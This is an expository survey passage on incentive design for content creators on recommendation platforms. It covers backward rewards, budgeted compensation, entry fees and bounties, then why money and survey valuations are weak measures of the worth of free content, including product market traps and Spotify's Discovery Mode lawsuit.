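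In the main step of the proof, let *T*<sub>k</sub> be the total reward for one user when *k* creators suit that user perfectly. A creator in the crowd earns (*n* + 1)*T*<sub>n</sub>/*n*, and one who leaves for an unserved user earns *T*₁. Monotonicity means that *T*<sub>n</sub> is at least *T*₁, so leaving never increases a creator's reward. The rule still rewards a tenth football channel that adds nothing for users who already have nine.

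The theorem shows that these rules can fail badly, but its game is extreme because each niche is worth slightly less than an equal share of the majority. If every niche had two users instead of one, five creators would earn $2.20 each covering football and five would earn $2 each serving niches, which would still leave four niches without a creator. An earlier result by the same group shows that when creators compete for engagement and the platform recommends the top *K* items, the share of user welfare lost is at most on the order of 1/log *K*.

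### Paying creators for what they add

Yao and colleagues keep the three merit-based properties and give up monotonicity. Under their *backward rewarding mechanisms*, a creator's reward depends only on their own match score and the scores of creators ranked below them. In the simplest family, the creator in position *i* receives

*f*<sub>i</sub>(σ<sub>i</sub> − σ<sub>i+1</sub>) + *f*<sub>i+1</sub>(σ<sub>i+1</sub> − σ<sub>i+2</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>σ<sub>n</sub>,

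where the platform chooses weights *f* that never increase down the list. If *f*₁ is 1 and the rest are zero, the best-matched creator earns their lead over the runner-up and everyone else earns nothing. In the football example, two creators who both cover football perfectly have no lead over each other, so both earn zero and either would do better to serve a neglected user. The ten creators spread out until each interest has one, and total utility reaches 20.

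The best choice of weights is the users' own attention weights, *f* = *r*. If the creator in position *i* is removed from a user's list, everyone below moves up one place, and the user's utility falls by *r*<sub>k</sub>(σ<sub>k</sub> − σ<sub>k+1</sub>) at each position *k* from *i* down. The sum of these losses equals the creator's reward, so each creator earns what they add to users' utility. A creator who switches items therefore changes their own payoff and social welfare by the same amount. The Clarke–Groves payments aligned private and total gains in a similar way.

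With these weights, an equilibrium always exists, and at least one equilibrium achieves the highest possible welfare. Creators who keep making profitable switches end up in an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. Suppose two creators can each serve either of two groups of ten users. Creator A scores 0.6 with the first group and 1 with the second, while creator B scores 1 with the first and 0.6 with the second. If A starts with the first group and B with the second, each earns 6 and total utility is 12. If A moved to the second group, it would earn only 4, because it would be rewarded for its lead over B, which is 0.4 per user. The same is true for B, so neither moves, although swapping places would raise the total to 20.

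Yao and colleagues tested the rules in simulations with ten creators, using both artificial users and a population of 2,550 users built from MovieLens ratings of 1,783 films. Backward rewards produced higher welfare than rewards for exposure or engagement, mostly by serving smaller groups better. The advantage narrowed when creators incurred a penalty for leaving their speciality.

It would be hard to persuade creators to accept these rules. A successful football channel could lose all its income if a rival copied it perfectly, even though its own videos were as good as before. Under payment per view, it would keep half. The platform also needs accurate match scores and attention weights. Yao and colleagues leave limited budgets to later work.

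### A live test with weighted users

Creators rarely know what reward every alternative would bring. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who try small changes and keep the ones that raise their reward. This can trap them near popular tastes. One simulation has five creators and five users, with one user in the middle of the space of tastes and four around the edge. Two creators stay with the central user, two each serve one outer user, and the last stays between the other two outer users and serves neither well. When the platform halves the reward for the central user, the creators spread out to serve all five.

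The general method gives each user or group a weight and updates it regularly:

new weight ∝ old weight × *e*<sup>−α × satisfaction</sup>.

If α is 0.5 and two groups start with weights of 1, the weight of a group with average satisfaction of 0.8 drops to 0.85 and the weight of a group with 0.2 rises to 1.15, after rescaling so that the weights still average 1. Yao and colleagues prove that a small update of this kind raises welfare when there are many creators and users fall into equal groups with nothing in common, but for real populations it is a rule of thumb.

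A platform can use the weights to pay creators more for serving neglected users. If it can't change payments, it can show those users a wider range of creators, either by choosing more randomly among the best matches or by considering more candidates. In a simulation with 200 creators and 2,000 users, considering more candidates worked best and improved every group's average utility. Extra payments helped small groups but slightly hurt large ones, and more random selection made utility more unequal.

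They then ran a three-week experiment on a large, unnamed short-video platform. Each of two arms paired 3% of creators with 3% of users, who saw only videos by creators in their own arm, so the researchers could observe how creators responded to each system. In the control arm, the system matched each user with the 1% of new videos it predicted to be most relevant. In the test arm, it gave more weight to user groups whose satisfaction, measured by likes per view, had recently fallen behind, and widened their pool of videos. A group with a weight just above 1 could receive the top 5% of new videos, and a group with a weight of 2.68 or more could receive the top 90%. The system updated the weights daily for hundreds of user groups.

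| Measure | Change relative to control |
|---|---|
| Likes per view | +1.13% |
| Views of newly posted videos | +0.76% |
| Views of videos less than two hours old | +3.7% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Daily active creators with over 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Other daily active creators | +0.06% |

Likes per view rose by 0.43% in the five largest groups and by 1.36% in the smallest ones. Yao and colleagues attribute the gains partly to creators making more content for niche groups. The experiment can't establish this, because the new rule also changed which existing videos people saw, and a wider choice alone could have raised likes. Activity among popular creators was 0.2% below control in the first week and 0.48% above it in the third. That would fit creators responding slowly to the rule, but the activity measure covers only how many creators were active, not what they made.

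This evidence is still stronger than the evidence for the other rules in this section, which rest on proofs and simulations. It supports giving more weight to neglected users, but it doesn't test backward rewards, which would require a platform to cut creators' pay when their subject becomes crowded.

### Why the platform can't simply ask

A platform that wants to keep a varied set of creators would like to know how large an audience each one needs. As creator 2's case showed, a creator who pays nothing for extra viewers has reason to overstate that number. When creators share an audience, overstating can also drive out another creator. Suppose there are twelve viewers and three creators, who need 3, 4 and 5 viewers to stay. The platform asks each creator for their minimum and gives them exactly that, starting with the smallest claim. If all three answer honestly, they all stay. But if the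 first creator claims to need 4, she gets one more viewer than she needs, the second gets 4, and the third leaves because only 4 viewers remain.

The claims are hard to check because the platform learns a creator's true minimum only when she leaves. The platform could instead make large claims risky. Suppose a creator needs either 3 viewers or 6, and can choose between 4 viewers for certain and a 60% chance of 6, with none otherwise. A creator who needs 3 takes the certain 4, because the gamble averages only 3.6. One who needs 6 takes the gamble, because 4 viewers are no use to her. The choice shows which minimum a creator has, but the gamble fails 40% of the time, and the platform then loses a creator it may have wanted to keep. A price for extra viewers, like the $2 boost described earlier, can separate the two kinds of creator without that loss.

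### Payments that ignore reported costs

A platform can also announce a payment rule and let creators decide whether to take part, without asking them to report anything. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study a platform with a fixed budget *B* and creators who each know their own cost in *Compensation Design*. They argue that auctions, in which creators would bid their costs, are impractical for a platform that must pay huge numbers of contributors continuously.

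Let *v*(*S*) be the value to the platform of a set *S* of participating creators. Adding a creator never lowers this value, but adds less when the platform already has many others, a property called submodularity. Each participant *i* receives

*B* × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)] / *v*(*S*).

For example, suppose the budget is $100, creator A alone is worth 60, creator B alone is worth 50, and both together are worth 80 because their work overlaps. If both take part, A gets 100 × 30/80 = $37.50 and B gets 100 × 20/80 = $25. If each has a cost of $30, B stays out and A gets the whole $100. Because the platform doesn't know the creators' costs, it overpays A, spending $100 for a value of 60 when paying each creator their cost would have bought 80 for $60.

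An equilibrium always exists if every cost is below the budget. A creator with cost *c* gains by joining a set *S* when *v*(*S* with the creator) × (1 − *c*/*B*) is greater than *v*(*S*). Every profitable decision to join or leave therefore raises the same quantity, which is *v*(*S*) multiplied by each participant's (1 − *c*/*B*). Because there are finitely many sets of creators, the joining and leaving must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

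Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that every such equilibrium achieves at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the value of the best set of creators whose total cost fits the budget, where λ is the highest creator's cost as a share of the budget. If no creator's cost exceeds 1% of the budget, the guarantee is 49.7%. No deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half, even when creators' work doesn't overlap. If a single creator's cost may be as large as the budget, deterministic rules no longer guarantee any fixed share of the best value, but a randomised rule still guarantees a third on average.

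A popular alternative pays each creator their *Shapley value*, which is the average of what they would add across every order in which the participants could have joined. It seems fairer to creators whose work overlaps, since neither is penalized for duplicating the other. But with a fixed budget, Anagnostides and colleagues found a case where Shapley payments have no pure equilibrium, so some creator always wants to join or leave. Both rules still guarantee about half the best value when individual costs are small and creators learn from experience well enough that, on average, they wouldn't have done better by always joining or always staying out.

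Shapley payments are already in commercial use. The start-up Parallel, which builds a search engine for AI agents, recently launched a service called Index that estimates each source's Shapley value and pays publishers and independent creators when agents use their work. The theorem doesn't imply that Index is unstable, because the counterexample depends on the budget and on how the contributions overlap.

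The guarantees also weaken when creators have more choice. If a creator can make any selection from *m* possible items, the best guarantee any rule can offer shrinks in proportion to 1/log *m*. The platform can see whether a creator took part, but it can't judge how much effort is worth rewarding without knowing the cost of each item.

### Shares fixed in advance

In the models discussed so far, one creator's work only makes another's less valuable. Creators who use AI tools may also benefit from each other, because the tools draw on what others have published. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models creators who choose how much effort to put in, when each creator's effort can also improve the quality of others' content. The platform sees quality but not effort.

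They show that there may then be no pure equilibrium in two standard contests, one that gives all the attention to the best item and one that divides attention in proportion to quality. Under either rule, effort that helps a rival can also reduce a creator's own audience. Their alternative assigns each creator a maximum share of attention before anyone starts work. A creator with maximum share *p* and quality *Q* receives *pQ*, whatever the others' quality, and any unused attention goes to filler such as AI-generated content.

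Under this rule, an equilibrium always exists if other creators' effort never reduces the benefit of a creator's own effort. One equilibrium is at least as good as every other for each creator and for total quality. Suppose two creators each have a share of 0.5, full effort lowers a creator's payoff by 0.3, and quality at full effort is 0.4 if the other does nothing and 0.8 if the other also works. If both work, each gets 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.1. If neither works, one who started alone would get 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Both outcomes are equilibria, so creators who begin by not working have no reason to start alone, even though each would be better off if both worked.

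Even in the good equilibrium, the rule gives each of the two creators 40% of the attention and the remaining 20% to filler, although both creators' items are better. If the platform gave that 20% to the creators, each creator's reward would again depend on the other's quality.

### Newcomers, entry fees and bounties

Reward rules also determine whether new creators can profitably enter. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) studies creators who choose quality between 0 and 1 and compete for a fixed total reward of 1. When the platform pays by rank, a newcomer can't profit against the established creators' equilibrium strategies if all creators have the same costs, perfect quality costs more than the whole reward, no rank's reward rises when the newcomer arrives, and the new last place earns nothing. When the platform instead divides the reward in proportion to quality,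 entry depends on how much it costs a creator to make an item of very low quality.

Zhu and colleagues see some benefit in the barrier, because if newcomers could keep joining, the average reward would shrink towards zero, and so would the quality that creators could afford. They also propose charging creators an entry fee and adding it to the rewards. The platform should use the money to lift the lowest rewards if it wants to raise average quality, or add everything left over to the top prize if it wants to raise the expected quality of the best item, provided in the second case that the cost of quality doesn't curve upwards too sharply.

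Suppose three creators compete for rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and producing quality *q* costs *q*. The platform then charges each creator a fee of 0.5 and changes the rewards to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. After the fee, the winner gets 1 and the others get nothing. The expected quality of the best item rises from 0.45 to 0.6, while average quality stays at one third. The fee lets the platform shift money to the winner without cutting any posted reward. It excludes nobody in this example, since even the last creator gets it back. Real creators would need the money in advance, and the model assumes they have it.

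Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, starts from the opposite worry, that newcomers invest too little because they expect nobody to see their work. A newcomer chooses quality μ, the chance that a viewer engages. The platform guarantees *q* early views and grants *H* more if enough of those viewers engage. Let *P*(μ) be the chance of passing this test, and *P*′(μ) how fast it rises with quality. The creator keeps a share α of the revenue, so she ignores the rest when she decides how much work to do. A one-time bounty for passing can correct this exactly:

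bounty = (1 − α) × [*q* + *HP*(μ) + μ*HP*′(μ)] / *P*′(μ),

evaluated at the quality that maximizes engagement minus the creator's cost. The term in brackets is the full benefit of slightly higher quality, and 1 − α is the part that the creator doesn't receive. Dividing by *P*′(μ) converts this into a prize, because a small improvement raises the chance of winning by only that much. The result requires costs to rise steeply enough that the creator has a single best choice.

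The bounty can cost the platform more than it earns from the engagement. In Nguyen's main illustration, a creator gets 10 guaranteed views and 20 more for passing, keeps half the revenue, bears a cost of 30μ² to produce quality μ, and needs three engaged viewers to pass. The optimal quality is about 0.56. Nearly every creator of that quality passes, so extra effort hardly changes the odds and the bounty has to be about 46. The platform would expect to pay 45 for engagement worth 17. With a pass mark of six, the optimal quality rises to about 0.76 and the bounty falls to 20. The expected payment is then 19 for engagement worth 22, which is still more than the platform's half of the revenue. The formula gives the creator the right incentive, but a platform that cares about its own profit might prefer lower quality.

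Nguyen also proves that a platform should deliver a fixed number of guaranteed views as early as possible. Early income is worth more to the creator, and the timing doesn't affect the test if viewers' responses don't change over time. When views and cash are both limited, the platform should use each until another unit would add no more value than it would elsewhere.

The two papers disagree about newcomers mainly because they make different assumptions about newcomers' abilities. In Zhu and colleagues' model of rank-based rewards, a newcomer has the same abilities as the existing creators, so keeping her out loses little. Nguyen assumes that the platform doesn't know how good a newcomer's work will be until it has shown some of it. A platform would probably want higher barriers for a newcomer who copies a popular format than for one who covers a subject nobody else does.

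### The size of the placement problem

A platform with full information might try to work out directly who should make what, without using incentives. This is the warehouse problem from the first section, known as *facility location*. Users are the customers, items are the possible sites, and the match score measures closeness. The aim is to choose the set of items that maximizes the sum of all users' best match scores.

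Choosing the best single item at each step doesn't always produce the best set. Suppose there are six users and room for two creators. One specialist would satisfy users 1 to 3, another would satisfy users 4 to 6, and a generalist would satisfy users 2 to 5. The generalist is chosen first because it satisfies four users, but either specialist then adds only one more, for a total of five. The two specialists together would satisfy all six.

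With six users, anyone can check every combination. In Yao and colleagues' film simulation, ten creators each choosing among 1,783 films have about 3 × 10³² possible joint choices. A real platform has millions of creators, who can also make new content. Anagnostides and colleagues note that choosing the most valuable set within a budget is NP-hard even when every cost is known, so no fast method can always find the best set unless P = NP. The best general guarantee for a fast method is about 63% of the best set's value.

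The problem is harder when creators need a minimum audience to stay. A new creator can draw viewers away from an existing one, who then leaves, as in the example with eight users. Adding a creator can therefore lower the total, so the 63% guarantee no longer applies. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that when extra participants can reduce the total value, a broad class of natural payment rules can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum.

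Reward rules don't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to search for a good arrangement. Under the marginal payments in *Compensation Design*, creators who keep making profitable changes may need exponentially many steps in the number of creators. With the fixed shares for creators with spillovers, any choice of shares guarantees a good equilibrium, but Ohayon and colleagues prove that finding the best shares is NP-hard. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation in the worst case.

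These are worst cases, and typical ones may be easier. When Ohayon and colleagues drew the links between creators at random, a simple method that favours creators with the lowest costs came close to the optimum with high probability as the number of creators grew. The short-video experiment sorted users into hundreds of groups and made small daily corrections without computing an optimum. A platform can therefore improve on its current ranking without solving the whole problem. But because it usually can't calculate the best possible outcome, it can't directly measure how much its users and creators are still losing.

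## Why money is a poor measure of the value of content

The reward rules in the previous section need a number for how much each user benefits from each item. An auction gets these numbers from bids. A platform that is free to users could try to get them by asking users what they would pay, as economists have done for Facebook, TikTok and Instagram. It could also try letting creators pay for a better position, and Spotify sells a version of this.

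### What money does in the standard theory

Money has three uses in an auction. It gives the designer a common unit for comparing one person's loss of $1 with another's gain of $6. It lets the people who gain from a decision compensate those who lose. It also discourages bidders from exaggerating, because a bidder who overstates an item's value may win and pay more than it is worth to them.

Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, noted that people were still confused about what "measurable utility" meant. Utility is measurable if a number can express how strongly one person prefers something, transferable if one person can hand it to another, and comparable if one person's units mean the same as another's. Quasi-linear utility has all three properties if every dollar counts equally.

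A feed that charges nothing per item has no prices to use as a common unit of value. The platform can count minutes of attention instead, but a minute, like a dollar, may be a larger sacrifice for one person than for another. Compensation is limited too. In the two-creator example, the three followers who want to keep creator 2 can't pay the borderline user for her loss. The platform can give her better items or fewer ads, but only if it knows what she lost. Likes are also a weak test of sincerity, because a user can like a hundred posts without giving up anything. A like doesn't distinguish a post she would have paid $5 to see from one that mildly amused her.

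If creators paid for placement, as advertisers do, their bids would depend partly on how much money they have. Boutilier and colleagues object that a recommender which only maximizes users' affinity ignores what creators gain and lose. Payments would take creators' interests into account, but they would favor creators with more money. Suppose a company selling vitamins earns $30 from a thousand extra views, while a retired nurse who posts about medication errors earns nothing and can spare $5. The company would outbid her even if she cared more about being heard and her viewers learned more.

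Both bids are sincere, but they show only how much each creator wants to be seen. A seller profits only when customers buy something, so a seller's bid contains some information about what customers want. The same isn't true of a bid for influence, because someone spreading a false rumour gains from each person who believes it. Money may also fail to compensate creators who want recognition. If no sum would make up for the nurse losing her readers, quasi-linear utility doesn't describe her preferences.

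### How wealth distorts the comparison

Suppose a creator has time for one more video, and two users want different subjects:

| | Poor user | Rich user |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in wellbeing from the preferred video | 8 | 5 |
| Most they would pay for it | $2 | $5 |
| Wellbeing from an extra dollar | 4 | 1 |

If the platform ranks the requests by payment, the creator makes the rich user's video and the smaller gain wins. The poor user offers less because she would have to give up more wellbeing for each dollar. (The example assumes that we can compare their wellbeing, which is a separate difficulty.)

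Economists traditionally defend choosing the $5 video on the grounds that the winner could compensate the loser. The rich user could give the poor user $3 and still be $2 ahead. The $3 would be worth 12 units to her, more than the 8 she would have got from her own video. Both would be better off if he actually paid her, but a free feed has no way to collect the payment, so she gets nothing.

The same problem affects a standard way of measuring welfare in dollars. A person's *money-metric utility* is the smallest income that would let her live as well as she does now if prices were at a fixed reference level. Blackorby and Donaldson (1988), in *Money metric utility*, showed that this measure is not always concave, so extra consumption can add more to it as a person becomes better off. Adding up this measure across people can therefore favour the rich.

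For example, suppose everyone spends their first $10 on food and the rest on entertainment. Food always costs $1 a unit. Entertainment costs $1 a unit now but $2 at the reference prices. A poor person with $8 buys only food, so her money-metric utility is $8. A rich person with $20 buys ten units of each, which would cost $30 at the reference prices. If $1 moves from her to him, her money-metric utility falls by $1 and his rises by $2. The total rises by $1, although she loses a unit of food and he gains only a unit of entertainment.

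*Money Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis* defends the measure by proving that, at competitive prices, the market's allocation has the highest possible money-metric total. It notes that such allocations can be equal or unequal, so adding up money metrics need not favour inequality. But the proof requires competitive prices, which posts in a free feed don't have, and a competitive allocation still depends on how much money each person started with.

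*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) models the wealth problem using mechanism design. Each participant privately knows how much they value an object and how much they value an extra dollar. The amount they would pay reveals only the ratio of the first value to the second. In our example, this ratio is 8/4 = $2 for the poor user and 5/1 = $5 for the rich user.

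They find that the competitive outcome is not always best. When the inequality is mainly between buyers and sellers, the best design charges buyers more than sellers receive and gives the difference to the poorer side in equal payments. When inequality is large among the buyers or among the sellers, controlling the price may be better, even though some people willing to trade at that price will be unable to.

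Suppose the platform redistributes money between the two users by selling the choice of subject for $4 and dividing the proceeds equally between them. The rich user buys and ends up 5 − 4 + 2 = 3 units ahead. The poor user receives $2, worth 8 units to her, so she does as well as if the creator had made her video. Neither has a reason to lie, because the price doesn't depend on what they report. But the platform must collect money from some users and pay it to others, which a free feed doesn't do.

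A platform doesn't set income taxes, and if the tax system leaves the poor user's dollar worth four times as much as the rich user's, ranking by payment still serves the smaller gain. The case for adjusting a ranking to help poorer users would be weaker if governments could deal with inequality through income taxes and leave individual markets alone. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) examines this question, starting from the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem, which shows that an income tax is enough if people differ only in their ability to earn and their preferences satisfy a technical condition.

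### Asking people what free services are worth

Researchers can measure how much people value a free service, which has no price, by offering them money to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered Facebook users in the United States between $1 and $1,000 to stop using it for a month. Each person accepted or refused a single amount. The researchers carried out the choices of one respondent in every 200, and paid those among them who had agreed to leave only after checking that they had stayed off Facebook. Answering honestly was therefore in each person's interest.

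The median user required $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the margins of error were wide and the fall may be due to chance. In a smaller experiment with European students, the median amount required to give up WhatsApp for a month was €536, compared with €97 for Facebook, €6.79 for Instagram and nothing for Twitter.

A larger survey of American internet users asked about losing whole categories of service for a year. No money changed hands:

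| Category | Median compensation required, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

These numbers are convincing evidence that a price of zero doesn't mean a value of zero, but they are less reliable as exact amounts. At $37.76 a month, a year of Facebook comes to $453, more than the $322 that people required to give up all social media for a year. This is partly because the second survey was hypothetical and included people who don't use Facebook. The European students also valued one month of WhatsApp at several times what Americans required to give up all messaging services for a year.

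Households earning between $100,000 and $150,000 required less money to give up Facebook than low-income households did, while those earning above $150,000 required more. So we can't correct the figures for income by assuming that richer people always name higher prices.

The experiments also measure the value of Facebook as a whole, whereas a ranking has to compare individual posts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an average of 50 minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, or 25 hours a month. If all of that time were on Facebook, $37.76 a month would come to about $1.50 an hour. This average includes messages from close friends and posts that the user barely noticed, so the platform can't use it to decide which of two posts to show next.

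### Paying for access and being paid to leave

The answer also depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Willingness to pay* is the most someone would pay to have a thing, and *willingness to accept* is the least they would take to give it up. With quasi-linear utility, the two are equal. If access to a service raises a person's utility by $10, she would pay up to $10 to get it and accept no less than $10 to give it up.

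The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) found in a pilot experiment, described in *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?*, that the median person would pay $1 for a month of Facebook but required $59 to give it up. This gap is exceptionally large. In many experiments, people require about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it (World Happiness Report, 2026). Psychologists call this pattern the endowment effect, since people seem to value things more once they own them.

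Sunstein (2019), in *Valuing Facebook*, found a similarly huge gap in a national survey covering several platforms, and suggests two further explanations. Some people may name a very low price to protest against paying for a service that has always been free. Others may spend hours on social media but decide, when they think about it, that it isn't worth paying for, which makes it what Sunstein calls a "Wasting Time Good". The $59 figure is probably closer to what users would lose if the low answers are protests, but $1 may be closer if people are recognising that they waste their time.

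The choice between what users would pay to stay and what they would accept to leave can reverse a decision. Suppose a change to the ranking would earn a producer an extra $100 a month but drive away ten users, each with Sunstein's median valuations. Their total loss is $10 by the first measure, so the change looks worthwhile, but $590 by the second, so it doesn't. The valuations don't determine whether users are entitled to the current feed or have to buy it, so someone has to decide.

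Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this concern. They also asked people to pick the best and worst options from lists that mixed losing services with taking salary cuts, a method they consider closer to willingness to pay. The results correlated at 0.91 with their main estimates. People therefore seem fairly consistent about which services matter more, even if the dollar amounts depend on the question.

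Valuations can also change with experience. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers then randomly chose some users to do so before the 2018 midterm elections, and checked that they did. Those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater wellbeing.

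After four weeks off Facebook, participants used it less and put a lower value on it. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* gives the fall in value as 14%. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate what users gain. The value may have fallen because people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, or because a month away weakened a habit and made them want it less. The improvement in wellbeing doesn't prove that their first valuations were mistaken either, since someone might reasonably give up a little happiness to stay informed.

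### When users would pay for everyone to leave

All of these figures assume that everyone else keeps using the platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without that assumption by asking American college students to value four weeks of TikTok or Instagram in three situations. In the first, only the student would leave. In the second, the researchers would already have asked the other participating students at the same university to leave in exchange for payment. In the third, the student chose whether all participating students, including themselves, would leave together.

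| Average value to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping their own account while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping their own account when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Keeping everyone's accounts, including their own | −$24 | −$6 |

The average student on TikTok would have required $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everybody to quit. TikTok therefore makes her $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used it. Quitting alone would make her another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so she stays.

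Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. Such a platform satisfies individual rationality, because each user does better by taking part than by staying out. Mechanism design normally treats the payoff from staying out as fixed, but here the platform's popularity lowers it. A company can raise what people would pay for its product by making life harder for those who don't use it, without improving the product. Users most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

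Students who don't use the platforms would also have paid for others to leave, on average $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary for policymakers by the same economists, reports that including these students raises the average payment to shut down TikTok on campus from $24 to $43. A platform that counted only its users' payments would miss the harm to non-users.

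The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or wanted others to spend less time on their phones. Students placed a large positive value on everyone keeping the apps, so the negative values for TikTok and Instagram don't come from the method alone.

The evidence for Instagram is weaker than for TikTok. The median Instagram user valued everyone keeping their accounts at $10, so the negative average comes from a minority with strong feelings. When asked a simpler question, 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without Instagram, while 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok. But only 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave, compared with 60% of TikTok users. The two methods therefore give opposite results for which platform is the worse trap.

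The dollar amounts are uncertain. Only about half of the users who started the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and all of them were students. The mass deactivation was never carried out, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to join. Respondents in the Instagram survey thought there was a 45% chance, on average, that enough students would join, and those who thought it more likely did not place a higher value on the platform. But the main result doesn't depend on the dollar amounts, because a large share of users chose to stay and also preferred that everyone leave.

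### Paying for placement on Spotify

In Spotify's Discovery Mode, producers pay instead of users. Musicians and labels accept lower royalties for a better chance of being recommended. Spotify charges nothing in advance, but takes a 30% commission on a selected song's recording royalties. The commission applies only when people hear the song in certain places, which Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists as Radio, Autoplay and the personalised playlists called Mixes.

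Selecting a song makes Spotify's system more likely to recommend it but doesn't guarantee a recommendation, according to LANDR's *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?*, a help page from a music distributor. Another distributor's page, Proton's *What is Spotify Discovery Mode*, adds that an artist needs at least 25,000 monthly listeners, and that the label and every collaborating artist must accept the commission.

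Unlike in an ad auction, everyone pays the same percentage and nobody can bid more. A musician who keeps 70% of the royalty needs 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many streams in these places to earn the same amount. So when a rights holder opts in, Spotify can infer that they expect at least 43% more streams there or want the exposure for some other reason, such as selling concert tickets, but it can't infer how much listeners will enjoy the song.

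The discount may also bring musicians little benefit if many accept it. Suppose two similar artists share 100,000 streams and each thousand streams pays $4. If only one opts in, that artist gets 75,000 streams. If both do, they split the streams equally again:

| | Artist B stays out | Artist B opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Artist A stays out | $200 each | A gets $100, B gets $210 |
| Artist A opts in | A gets $210, B gets $100 | $140 each |

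Each artist earns more by opting in, whatever the other does, but when both opt in, they end up with $60 less than if neither had. Listeners hear the same mix of songs as before, and Spotify keeps the difference. These numbers are invented, and real artists could gain if the feature introduced them to people who then listened elsewhere at the full royalty. But the example shows how artists could be willing to pay because they fear losing their place, much as students are willing to pay for TikTok because they fear being left out.

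In November 2025 a Spotify subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued the company over the feature. Her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), calls it a "modern form of payola", the old practice of paying radio stations to play records. She says that she prefers music outside the mainstream but that Spotify kept recommending stars such as Drake and Justin Bieber while advertising its playlists as personal. She also accuses Spotify of secretly selling recommendations to the highest bidder. That doesn't match the published terms, under which everyone pays the same 30%. But a listener who saw a playlist "made for you" might still not expect royalties to affect it.

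Spotify called the lawsuit "nonsense". In a statement printed by Rolling Stone India, the company said that Discovery Mode doesn't buy plays or affect the playlists its editors choose, and that it discloses the feature in the app and on its website. Spotify could also argue that charging only for actual streams is fairer to musicians without savings than charging in advance. But wealth still matters, because an artist who lives on royalties will find it harder to give up 30% of them than one with other income.

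No court has decided who is right. On 30 April 2026, in *Capolongo v. Spotify USA Inc*, federal judge John Koeltl (2026) sent the dispute to private arbitration because Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms of use. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* reports that he also dismissed the claims she had brought on behalf of other subscribers and paused the case until the arbitration ends. Capolongo estimated her own losses at $5 to $21, far less than the $215 arbitration fee. If a million subscribers had each lost $5, their losses would total $5 million, but few would spend $215 to recover $5.

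Regulators don't face that obstacle. A week before the ruling, the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation into alleged payola at Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, according to the law firm Benesch (2026). The investigation could matter for other platforms too, since Benesch warns that regulators may treat undisclosed payments for recommendations as deceptive in other industries.

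### What could replace prices

A defender of mechanism design can reply that a platform doesn't need to price every post. Subscriptions, artificial credits and weights that adjust for wealth could each do part of what money does in an auction.

A subscription gives the platform a reason to care whether users find the whole service worthwhile. Because renewing costs money, it is a better test of sincerity than a like. But a $10 fee shows only that each subscriber values the service at $10 or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the median person gets five to ten times as much value from video services as subscribers typically pay. A fee also excludes people like the poor user, who would gain 8 units but can spare only $2. Nor does it free people from a collective trap, because they will pay to avoid being left out.

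A subscription service can get more information by dividing each person's fee among the creators that person chooses. Suppose one subscriber plays 900 songs a month and another plays 100, and each pays $10. If the service pools the fees and pays per play, the first subscriber's favourites receive $18 and the second's receive $2. If it divides each fee separately, each subscriber's favourites receive $10. Every subscriber then has the same influence over payments, however much they listen.

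Artificial credits apply the same idea to the ranking. The platform gives everyone an equal budget that they can spend only on influencing what it recommends or commissions. Suppose the creator from the earlier example makes one video this week and one next week, and the two users want different subjects each time. The poor user would gain 8 units from her choice in either week, but would pay only $2 each time. The rich user would gain 5 units from his choice this week and 3 next week, and would pay $5 and $3. He therefore wins both weeks in a money auction, for a total gain of 8 units.

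If each person has 100 credits, she might put 50 on each week while he puts 62 on this week and 38 on next week. He wins the first and she wins the second, for a total of 5 + 8 = 13. Neither can do better by moving credits, because winning both weeks would take more than 100. The total is much higher than the auction's but below the 16 that would come from choosing her subject both times. Credits show which week matters more to each person, but not that her gains are larger than his.

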